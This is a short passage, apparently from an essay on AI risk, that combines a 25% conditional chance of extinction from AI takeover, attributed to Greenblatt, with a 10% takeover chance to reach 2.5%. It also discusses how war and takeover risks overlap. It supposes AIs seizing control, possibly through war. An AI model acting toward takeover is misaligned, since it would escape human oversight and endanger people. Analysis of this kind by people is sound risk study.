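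Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction is far larger than any of these figures, but it applies only if AIs take over. With a 10% chance of takeover, the overall chance of extinction that way would be 2.5%. Adding that to the risk from war would count some deaths twice, because AIs could take over through a war. A war could also make a takeover more likely without any AI fighting in it, if frightened governments rushed to use systems they couldn't control.
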